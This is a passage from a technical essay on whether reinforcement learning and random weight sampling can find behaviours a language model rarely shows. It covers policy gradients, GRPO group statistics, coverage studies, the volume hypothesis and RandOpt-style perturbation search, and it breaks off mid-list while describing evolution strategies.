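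Suppose there are three positions, with unknowns a, b and c. The input 110 has an odd label, so a + b is odd. The input 011 has an even label, so b + c is even. The input 111 has an odd label, so a + b + c is odd. Comparing the first and third equations gives c = 0. The second then gives b = 0, and the first gives a = 1, so only the first position counts.

For 60 bits, 70 random examples are enough to determine the parity more than 99.9% of the time, and the calculation takes a few hundred thousand simple operations. Each new equation that doesn't follow from the earlier ones rules out half of the remaining parities, so 60 of them determine all 60 bits. Averaging the examples into a gradient destroys nearly all of this information, so the limit comes from the method rather than the problem. Shoshani and Shamir also cite proofs that gradient training can learn any parity with a network contrived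 to carry out Gaussian elimination as it trains.

Elimination needs every label to be correct, because a single wrong equation can change the whole solution. Barak and colleagues note that if even a small share of the labels are wrong, researchers believe any method of finding k relevant bits out of n takes a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Nobody has proved this, but several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

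## Can reinforcement learning teach a behaviour the model almost never shows?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an example of the target. A model writes outputs, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use it to improve language models at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Reinforcement learning still has the problem described in the last section, that the gradient of the hit probability p is tiny when the target is rare.

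### The policy gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if the checker accepts y and 0 otherwise. The average reward is Σ π(y) × r(y), which equals p. To raise it, the program needs the average's gradient with respect to the model's weights, written ∇.

1. Only π depends on the weights, so the gradient of the average reward is Σ r(y) × ∇π(y).
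2. The gradient of log π(y) is ∇π(y) divided by π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y).
3. Substituting this gives Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y), which is the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y) over the model's own outputs.

This average is the *policy gradient*. A program can estimate it from a batch of outputs and their scores, without looking inside the checker. Failed outputs have a reward of 0, so they add nothing to the estimate. Each successful output changes the model in the same way as training on a known example would. The model can therefore learn from its own successes, but it first has to produce them by chance.

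If the model writes a sentence without the letter e once in a million tries, a batch of 1,000 sentences has a 99.9% chance of containing none, and the estimated gradient is then exactly zero. About one batch in 1,000 contains such a sentence, and its estimate is about 1,000 times too large, so the estimates are still correct on average.

Most programs subtract a baseline from every reward to reduce noise. This doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero. The baseline gives failures a negative weight, so the update makes them less likely. On average this pushes the model towards the target, but when p is one in a million, the average push from a failure is about a millionth as strong as the push from a success, and noise will hide it.

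### Groups that teach nothing

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), draws a group of attempts at each problem and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, the average is 1/16, so the success has a weight of 15/16 and each failure has a weight of −1/16. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so every weight is 0 and the group has no effect.

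Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, give the chance that a group is useful as

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

If a behaviour has a small probability p of appearing in each attempt, the chance that N attempts include both a success and a failure is about 1 − (1 − p)^N, because the chance that all of them succeed, p^N, is negligible. With p = 1%, it takes about 100 attempts on average to get both, and about 230 attempts for a 90% chance of both. Training programs often use groups of 8, and only 7.7% of those groups would include both and so be useful.

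Li and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, sampling a group of 8 attempts at each problem. More than 40% of the attempts contributed nothing to the updates, and the share of groups in which every attempt failed peaked near 95% early in training. They then moved attempts from easy problems to hard ones, using each problem's success rate on the previous pass through the data. This improved benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points on average, and they estimate that dividing attempts equally among problems would have taken about twice the computation to reach the same scores.

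Reallocating attempts helps only when success is moderately rare. With an upper limit of 128 attempts, a problem with a 1% success rate per attempt has a 72% chance of at least one success, but a problem with a one-in-a-million success rate has a chance of about 0.013%. Changing the training objective can help in the same moderate range. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that GRPO and a similar method failed to learn a text maze reliably when the model initially rarely found the shortest path. A different objective did better, mainly where successes were rare but still attainable.

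### A task with no successes at all

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied what happens when training never sees a success. Their task uses a star-shaped graph in which ten branches run outwards from a centre, each ten points long. The prompt lists the connections in text, and the model has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with four methods:

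- Dr. GRPO, a simplified form of GRPO, rewards only the final answer.
- VinePPO also scores each step of an answer. It lets the model finish the answer several times from just before the step and just after it, then compares the success rates.
- Progress Rewards scores steps in the same way, but a different model, the *prover*, finishes the answers.
- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards the model for getting at least one success among N attempts, which should encourage varied answers.

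All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though three include features meant to help when rewards are scarce. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because all four worked on a version with three branches of three points, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%.

VinePPO gives partial credit by comparing how often completions from before and after a step pass the same checker, so a step scores zero if none of them pass. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore tried Progress Rewards, with provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems. About half or more of the steps then had a non-zero score, but the model still solved none of the problems, and its answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters. The researchers suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained.

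Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning failed for another reason. When success was rare, it gave failures very large negative weights, which also made the model repeat itself. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the repetition but produced no successes.

### Why easier problems can help

Adding easier problems to the training data solved the task without any change to Dr. GRPO, but not all easy problems worked:

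| Added graphs | Solves ten branches of ten points? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five points | Yes | The model learned a method that transfers |
| Two branches of five points | No | It often tried only two branches before answering |
| Five branches of two points | No | It looked the answer up in the list of connections |
| All of the above | Yes | It learned to solve every type |

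Training a model only on graphs with five branches of five points raised its probability of solving a hard graph from nearly zero to about 65%, even though it never solved one during training.

Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the easier problems teach reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end and going back to try another. With those skills, the model searches through a few sensible actions instead of all possible token sequences. Anyone choosing the easier problems has to guess which skills will transfer, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend mixing all available difficulties. Their evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, and this approach still requires some problems the model can already solve.

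### Changing the starting probability

A more direct test is to change the base model's hit probability and then apply the same training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) did this to test the *coverage principle*, which holds that pretraining makes later training possible mainly by giving good outputs a probability that isn't negligible. "Coverage" here means the hit probability, not the share of problems solved. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) uses the share of problems solved in many draws as a practical stand-in for this probability, but warns that the two are not the same.

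The target was an exact film quotation about a box of chocolates. Clay and colleagues prepared three versions of each model. They trained the quotation into one version, left another unmodified, and trained a third to avoid the quotation. They then rewarded each version only for producing the full quotation. The table gives the probability of the quotation before and after this training, measured from 10,000 samples:

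| Model | Trained in | Unmodified | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

The largest unmodified model learned nothing, while a smaller one that started with a 3.52% success rate learned the behaviour almost perfectly after about 40 steps without progress. By the rule of three, no successes in 10,000 samples means only that the success rate is probably below 0.03%, so longer training might have found a success. Qwen3-1.7B's hit probability rose about twentyfold and might have risen further in a longer run, although Clay and colleagues say the model failed entirely.

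They repeated the experiment on one competition problem with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they rewarded only the right answer, the unmodified model's success rate rose from 3.9% to 10.2%. They then added partial credit, using another language model to reward up to five intermediate results, and the success rate reached 92.2%. On the quotation, partial credit based on the number of edits needed to reach the target raised Qwen3-1.7B's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%.

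Clay and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that a good enough reward can teach behaviour the base model almost never shows. A success rate of 3.9% means about five correct answers in 128 samples, so even a group of 8 samples would contain a success more than a quarter of the time. Even with partial credit, the version trained to avoid the answer never reached it, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. They also had a known solution to a single problem to design the partial credit around, which someone working on an unsolved problem would not have.

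### Counting successful groups

The number of successes needed for learning is easier to study when every probability is known. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) does this with short text puzzles. In one puzzle, the player is in a room with a locked chest, a key and a hammer. In most games, each try with the key has an 80% chance of opening the chest. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works but the hammer does. Every failed attempt gives the same message, so the player can't tell from it whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed.

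If a lock changes in 5% of games, a player should believe after k failures that it has changed with probability

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. When only one attempt is left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes 44%, so the player should switch after two failures.

They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning then lowered the first figure to 10%, where the key was the better choice, and raised the second to 77%, where the hammer was better.

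To make switching rare, they replaced most of the scripted games with games by a player who switched too late. In the resulting training data, the share of decisions after two failures that were switches ranged from one in 23 to one in 23,000. Each reinforcement learning run used 102,400 attempts and rewarded only leaving the room in time.

When the starting rate of switching from the key to the hammer was one in 23, nine of ten runs with groups of four learned to switch. When it was one in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs did. Training also cut the base models' small probability of using the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and kept earning rewards.

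In most runs, the model learned to switch tools after failures on either all nine test rules or none of them. Each rule paired a different obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 produced switching on none of the rules, 53 on all nine and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one rule during training, yet its probability of using that tool there rose by 93 percentage points. The models had learned a general habit of switching after failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that successes on any rule strengthen a shared mechanism, but they haven't looked inside the models to check.

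The best predictor of a run's outcome was the expected number of *successful groups*, meaning groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. If one attempt at problem i succeeds in this way with probability q_i, and each problem appears r times in groups of N, the expected number is

Σ r × (1 − (1 − q_i)^N)

They calculated the expected number of successful groups from the base model before training. Because sampling would rarely show such a success, they computed the model's exact probability of switching and sampled only the rest of the game. About one in ten runs learned to switch when the expected number was about 10, half when it was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80.

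This count explains why large groups did worse with the same number of attempts. With 400 problems in groups of 256 attempts, only one of ten runs learned to switch, compared with nine of ten in groups of four. If only 5% of the locks have changed, about 20 of the 400 problems can reward a switch, and extra successes in one group add little. When the same 400 problems were shown eight times, still in groups of 256, all ten runs learned to switch.

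The count also predicted how much more training the rare switch needed. At a rate of one in 232, no run had succeeded on the original training budget, so ten runs received four times that budget and another ten received eight times. Fifteen of the 20 learned to switch; the prediction was 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula predicts that a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have a 50% chance of learning it.

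Continuing a run also worked better than restarting it. With the same total budget, nine of ten seeds succeeded in a single run, but only three of ten succeeded when the budget was split into eight fresh starts. Restarting throws away the small increases in probability from early successes.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested twelve changes to the training method, including using models with 1.3 million and 85 million parameters as well as their usual 10.7 million. Counting successful groups always predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or problems. They detected no effect of model size, but a lower learning rate could double or triple the number of groups needed. These models are tiny, the language has only 108 tokens, and all the rules share one pattern. The researchers couldn't repeat the test with a 7-billion-parameter model because it won only 60% of the ordinary games.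 The threshold of 35 may therefore be very different for a large model or another task.

### What this means for a rare behaviour

Suppose a threshold of 35 successful groups did apply, and every problem had the same hit probability, p. With p at one in 10,000 and groups of 16 samples, the chance that a group contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. The run would need about 22,000 groups (35/0.0016).

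| Hit probability | Useful groups of 16 | Groups for 35 successful ones | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 236 | 3,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 22,000 | 350,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | 2.2 million | 35 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0000016% | 2.2 billion | 35 billion |

When p is much smaller than 1/N, the number of attempts is about 35/p for any group size. That is 35 times the average number needed to find a single hit, or about 5 more bits. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed for the first success. It helps afterwards, because the behaviour can become common enough that later searches need very few draws.

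The table assumes that p stays fixed until the threshold. In the puzzle world, p rose as successes accumulated, especially when problems were repeated, so fewer groups were enough. But p fell when training kept rewarding a more common alternative.

Success on one problem may also not help with others. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), a model that found a rare solution became much more likely to find it again, but only on the same problem. On 60 hard problems, the solve rate rose from 10% to 28%, with no sign that the gain spread to other hard problems. If the model needs separate successes on each problem, the total compute needed grows with the number of problems.

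### Does training find new behaviour or repeat the old?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one try per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

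In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved on the first try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries fell. In the AIME 2024 competition, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes correct answers more frequent without adding new ways of reasoning.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the correct answers to the hardest solvable GSM8K problems and found at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Their evidence that the base model would readily write the trained model's solutions is more limited, because it comes from 16 solutions to each of two problems.

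The group formula explains the loss of coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that a model may be able to solve a problem in 256 draws and still have no success in a training group of 8. For example, if each draw succeeds with probability p = 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 draws, but also a 92% chance of failing all 8 draws in a group. When all 8 fail, the problem contributes nothing to the update, and updates from other problems may make a correct solution even less likely.

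Other results fit the view that training mostly reinforces behaviour the model already shows. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that, when always picking its top-scoring token, a model solved only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random draws. But it solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so this is weak evidence about rare behaviour. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that coverage at 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

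Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the model already tends to do. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards on a narrow set of mathematics problems improved a Qwen model that was already strong in mathematics. In a similar test with an OLMo model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%.

The claim that training can't go beyond the base model needs a cut-off below which a behaviour counts as absent. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that standard training can't produce an output whose initial probability is exactly zero. But a softmax gives every output some probability, so Yue and colleagues use realistic limits such as 128 or 1,024 draws, which can reveal behaviour with up to about 7 or 10 bits of rarity. If training raised a behaviour's probability from one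 in a million to one in two, it would only have reweighted existing outputs, but someone drawing 1,024 samples from the base model would almost certainly not have seen that behaviour.

Several studies report gains of this kind. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models learned to solve families of programming problems that the pretrained models had failed in every one of many attempts. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose suddenly to almost 100%. The training used aids such as an initial phase with partial credit and a sequence of increasingly difficult problems, so the models learned from more than a pass-or-fail reward on the hard problems.

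*KARL* (2026), which trains an agent to search through documents, reports progress on questions that the original model had failed in all 16 attempts. These questions weren't in the training set, so the agent must have learned something general. However, a model with a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time, so the original model may already have been able to answer many of these questions.

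*Ring-Zero* (2026) found that, in a model with a trillion parameters, coverage at 1,024 draws rose early in training and then levelled off, while first-try success kept rising. Both sides could therefore be right about different stages of the same run. The puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues support a similar compromise, because the same method taught the rare behaviour above the threshold for successful groups and strengthened the common behaviour below it.

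### When each model has better coverage

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same training can lower a model's coverage on one task and raise it on another. After a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on 48,000 mathematics problems, its first-try results on mathematics improved, but its coverage at 1,024 draws usually fell. On BoxNet, a task at which the base model rarely succeeded, the training raised first-try success from 3.8% to 9.9% and coverage from 34% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues also cite ProRL, a 2025 study that reported wider coverage after prolonged training.

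The paper explains this by describing the model as choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. In this account, training favours the strategies that work on the most relevant training problems, keeps their probabilities relative to each other the same as in the base model, and suppresses the rest. A theorem gives the conditions under which the base model has better coverage at N draws, and those under which the trained model does.

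The base model has higher coverage at N draws than the trained model if training removes every valid strategy for a large enough share of the problems that the base model could usually solve in N draws. For example, suppose that N = 1,024 and that training removes every valid strategy for at least 20% of all problems. Suppose also that the base model's hit probability is above 0.29% on at least 95% of all problems. A hit probability of 0.29% gives about a 95% chance of at least one hit in 1,024 draws, so the base model's coverage is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The trained model's coverage is at most 80%, because it can't solve the problems for which it has lost every valid strategy.

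The trained model has higher coverage at 1,024 draws if it makes enough very rare successes much more likely. Suppose the base model's hit probability is at most 1 in 4,096 on at least 20% of the problems. It has at most a 25% chance of solving each of these in 1,024 draws, so its coverage is at most 80% + 20% × 25%, or 85%. If the trained model's hit probability is above 0.29% on at least 95% of all problems, its coverage is at least 90%.

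Both cases use only strategies the base model already had, so better coverage after training doesn't prove the model has learned a new one. Cheng and colleagues looked for new strategies by comparing 16 solutions from each model to each of 240 questions. Of the trained model's solutions, 12.7% used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16. But a strategy that the base model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 solutions 44% of the time, so many of these strategies may not have been new.

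The theorem also assumes that the model carries out every valid strategy perfectly and that the training problems share no features. It explains how training can widen or narrow coverage, but applying it to a real model would require knowing which strategies work on each problem and how often the base model chooses them.

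## Can good weights be found by random sampling?

Reinforcement learning samples a model's outputs and uses them to adjust its weights. A searcher can also sample the weights directly from all possible settings and check each sample against a set of training examples that the network has to get right.

### Guess-and-check

*Guess-and-check* means drawing complete sets of weights at random until one fits the training data. This is unguided sampling, so it takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the chance that a random network fits. A network that guessed at random among ten categories would have a one in 10^30 chance (100 bits) of labelling 30 examples correctly, and a one in 10^600 chance (about 2,000 bits) of labelling 600 correctly.

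Guess-and-check is impractical for building useful networks, but researchers study it because it may explain why networks *generalise*, meaning that they give right answers on examples that were not in their training data. Large networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so many different settings of the weights fit, and some of those fail on new examples. Gradient training usually ends at a setting that generalises, and most researchers credit gradient descent itself for this.

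*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival explanation called the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well have much more total probability than those that don't. If so, nearly any method that fits the data will usually find a good network.

The arithmetic for imperfect checkers shows when to expect this. Suppose a random draw gives a perfect network with probability p. A bad network, meaning one that is wrong on at least 10% of inputs, passes n random examples with probability at most 0.9^n, so the checker's false-acceptance rate is no higher than that. Among the networks that fit, the ratio of perfect to bad ones is therefore at least p/0.9^n. Thirty examples give less than 5 bits of evidence, and 600 give 91. If p is 2^-100, 658 examples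 are enough for even odds between a perfect network and a bad one.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises earlier theoretical work along these lines, which adds that simple functions tend to have a much higher p because many different weight settings compute them. The number of examples needed grows only with the bits of rarity, but the number of guesses doubles with each bit, so the argument explains generalisation but doesn't make guess-and-check practical.

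### Conflicting experiments

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022, after finding that guess-and-check generalised about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. Peleg and Hein disputed this in 2024, attributing the result to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised the networks and scaled the loss. In their own experiments, gradient descent generalised better. Widening the network helped gradient descent but not guess-and-check.

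Peleg and Hein could use no more than 32 training examples in two categories, because the number of guesses needed grows so quickly with the number of examples. A 2026 study by Yang and colleagues used much more data and estimated the volumes with a technique from molecular simulation. In many of their models, typical weights that fitted the data generalised at least as well as those from gradient training.

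### Width hurts and depth helps

Alexander and colleagues chose *matrix factorisation* because it is simple enough to allow proofs. In this task, a network must reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries. This is possible only because the table has low *rank*, meaning that a few patterns of numbers generate all of it. For example, a ten-by-ten multiplication table has 100 entries but rank 1, because every row is a multiple of the first.

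The network represents the table as a product of several weight matrices. Its depth is the number of matrices, and its width is the size of the inner ones. Alexander and colleagues prove two results about guess-and-check:

- As the width grows, generalisation gets worse, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the training data.
- As the depth grows, generalisation improves until it is perfect.

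The first result covers many ways of drawing the weights. The second requires a linear network with normally distributed weights, rescaled so that the product keeps the same size.

Standard facts about random matrices suggest why. In a very wide network, each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so the entries behave like independent noise, and fitting some of them gives no information about the rest. A product of many random matrices tends towards rank 1, so deep networks are biased towards simple tables even before training.

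Gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth they tried. Earlier work had already proved that it does so in wide networks of this kind, so they believe the first result gives the first proven case in which guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent. The volume hypothesis therefore can't hold for every network, but matrix factorisation is too simple to show whether it holds for large ones.

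### More data narrows the gap

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments disagreed because they used different amounts of data. They trained small image classifiers on 30, 300 or 600 pictures of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with ten categories in each dataset. Every weight was either +1 or −1, so the smallest network had 2^75,958 possible settings.

They couldn't find a fit to 600 pictures by guessing, so they used the *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a method from statistical physics. It estimates how many weight settings have each combination of training accuracy and test accuracy:

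1. The program flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and measures both accuracies again.
2. If the new combination is rarer than the old one by the current estimates, the program accepts the change. Otherwise it accepts with a probability equal to the old count divided by the new count.
3. It raises the estimated count for the combination where it ends up, which makes later visits less likely.
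4. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it repeats the process with smaller adjustments.

A single estimate took up to 645 hours. Guess-and-check would almost certainly give the test accuracy that is most common among the weight settings that fit all the training data. The table compares this accuracy with that of gradient descent for the smallest network.

| Pictures | Training examples | Typical random fit | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
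|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Three network shapes, two sets of pictures and two versions of gradient training give 12 such comparisons. The gap shrank in all 12 between 30 and 300 examples, but between 300 and 600 it shrank in only eight and grew in four. Most of those four increases are small compared with the variation between training runs.

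The conclusion also depends on how one measures the gap. With 30 examples of the digits in the table, the random fit made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4 over the same increase in data. More data makes the typical random fit much better, but gradient descent was ahead in every comparison. Networks with two-valued weights may not behave like ordinary ones.

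### The odds of drawing a language model

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, studied the 31-million-parameter version of Pythia, a language model. They estimated a chance of about one in 10^360,000,000 that random weights, drawn as they would be at the start of training, would behave almost exactly like the trained model.

That is 1.2 billion bits of rarity, nearly 50 times as many as Shakespeare's complete works have on the monkeys' keyboard.

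Scherlis and Belrose counted a network as behaving the same as the trained model if the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions was at most 0.01 nats. They started from the trained weights, picked a random direction, and searched for the distance at which the divergence reached this limit. Repeating this in many directions shows how far the region of similar networks extends.

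In n dimensions, a direction's contribution to the volume grows as the nth power of the distance the region extends in that direction. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in rare directions that a random sample misses, so plain random sampling usually gives an estimate that is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose used importance sampling to favour directions in which the model's behaviour changes slowly. They identified these directions from gradient statistics that the training program already keeps. They then weighted each point in the region by the probability of drawing it at the start of training.

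This raised the estimate, but they say it's still unclear how close it is to the truth. If each weight is a 32-bit number, tossing a coin for every bit would produce the exact trained weights with a probability of one in 2^992,000,000. That probability is higher than the estimate, even though it requires every bit to match. So either the starting distribution makes the trained weights especially unlikely, or the estimate is still much too low.

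A looser definition of similar behaviour helps only a little. Based on the measured trend, allowing 100 times as much divergence would remove about 31 million of the 360 million zeros. The estimate also covers only the region around one trained network. Other weight settings may produce equally good text in different ways, so the chance of drawing some good language model must be higher, by an unknown amount.

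The same method gave some support to the volume hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters to fit its training images but do badly on a separate set. By the end of training, the region around this network was smaller than the one around a normally trained network.

### Sampling near a pretrained model

The odds change completely if the search starts from a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola added a small random number to every weight of a pretrained language model and tested whether the result did better on a given task. They call the probability of success the *solution density*:

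δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random changes, s for the score on the task and m for the required improvement. This is a hit probability in which each draw is a set of weights.

Gan and Isola measured the share of random weight changes that improved performance in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. This share rose steadily with model size, including when only improvements of at least five percentage points counted. On some tasks, most random changes helped. They suggest that this could partly explain why training on random rewards sometimes works.

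The improved models were specialized. A change that helped with arithmetic might hurt chemistry, and the rankings on different tasks were less similar in larger models. The pretrained weights are therefore a compromise between many tasks, and there are better weights for each task nearby.

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt. It makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on a small set of questions, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by a vote among their outputs. In most of their tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, RandOpt matched or beat reinforcement learning with the same amount of training computation.

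The vote accounts for much of that advantage, because the reinforcement-learning models gave only one answer per question. Voting also raised their accuracy. On Countdown, a task where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the gap between the methods narrowed as training went on.

Many of the gains also came from better-formatted answers. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised the accuracy of a model with 3 billion parameters to 86.7%. Newly accepted answers made up 31.3% of the test. This included 19.0% of the test where the original model had already solved the problem but had written the answer in a format that the checker rejected. In the other 12.3%, the original model's answer had been wrong.

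Luck can make a changed model look better than it is. If 5,000 copies all had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent mistakes, the best would score about 73% on a 200-question test. Real copies share most of their mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but only a test on new questions can show which copies have improved. The accuracies reported for RandOpt come from such tests.

### Random changes to the scores work as well

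In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and tested whether they depend on the weights. Changing a single layer recovered much of the improvement. They then changed only the output scores, without changing any weights.

Each variant in this version has a fixed list of random numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary, which the program adds to the model's scores at each step. Adding 0.7 to a token's score doubles its odds against a token whose number is 0, and this applies in every answer the variant writes. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt.

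They also tested ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.7, followed by a vote without any selection. The table gives results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 voters in each of the last three columns. The search over weights tried 5,000 variants, and the search over output scores tried 1,000.

| Task | Original model | Changed weights | Changed output scores | Ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
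| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

In a separate comparison with 5,000 variants each, the two kinds of random change were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Changed scores did better on three combinations, all with reasoning tasks, and worse on three, all with other tasks.

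For a strong model, most of the gain comes from voting over varied answers. Selection matters more for weak models, whose ordinary samples are often wrong. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 37.4% with changed weights and 34.3% with ordinary sampling at its best temperature.

Higher accuracy can also be misleading. On the chemistry task, changing the same small model's weights raised its accuracy to 24.9%, mainly because it named the most common type of reaction more often. Always naming that type would have scored 31.9%.

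Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity between the two methods by noting that a small change to the weights affects the answer only through the output scores. A linear approximation of that effect correctly predicted about 90% of the cases in which the top token changed. They claim that the gains don't require specialists near the pretrained weights, not that no such specialists exist. They tested no language model above 7 billion parameters, and Gan and Isola found the highest densities in larger ones.

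### Some behaviours have no experts nearby

In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran a smaller search on 18 language models. For each task, they tried 300 random changes to the weights, kept the 20 that scored highest, and retested them on new questions. They counted a changed model as an expert if it still beat the original.

On GSM8K, random sampling found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, only four of the 20 selected models passed the second test, so most of the apparent improvements were luck.

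They then searched for nine behaviours, including answering in a given language, returning the last word of the input, and applying a letter cipher. To see why some were easier to find, they taught each behaviour with a *shift adapter*, which adds one fixed list of numbers to a model's internal values at every layer, whatever the input. They measured how wide the region of working shifts was for each behaviour by scaling and rotating the learned shift to see how far it could move before half the improvement disappeared.

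Random search found experts for 17% of the model-behaviour pairs with regions in the widest quarter, and for none of those in the narrowest quarter. It found no experts in any model for the three behaviours with the narrowest regions. All 5,400 draws for each of these behaviours failed, so by the rule of three the average density of experts is probably below 0.06%, provided the first test didn't discard any.

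Gröger and colleagues conclude that an expert is a random change that happens to land in the right region. The correlation between width and success supports this, but it was moderate (0.43), and they calculated it only for the eight models in which the search found an expert for at least one of the nine behaviours.

The geometry also suggests that the experts didn't land near the centre. Typically, half the improvement remained after a rotation of up to 50 degrees, and in a thousand or more dimensions a random direction is almost never that close to a given one. But an expert only had to beat the original model, so moving slightly in the right direction may have been enough.

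### Evolution strategies on large models

RandOpt makes all its draws around one starting point. Evolution strategies use each round of draws to move that point, and then draw again.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, report the first successful use of this method on all the weights of models with billions of parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The program makes 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise to the weights of each.
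2. Each copy answers the training questions, always picking its top-scoring token, and receives an average reward.
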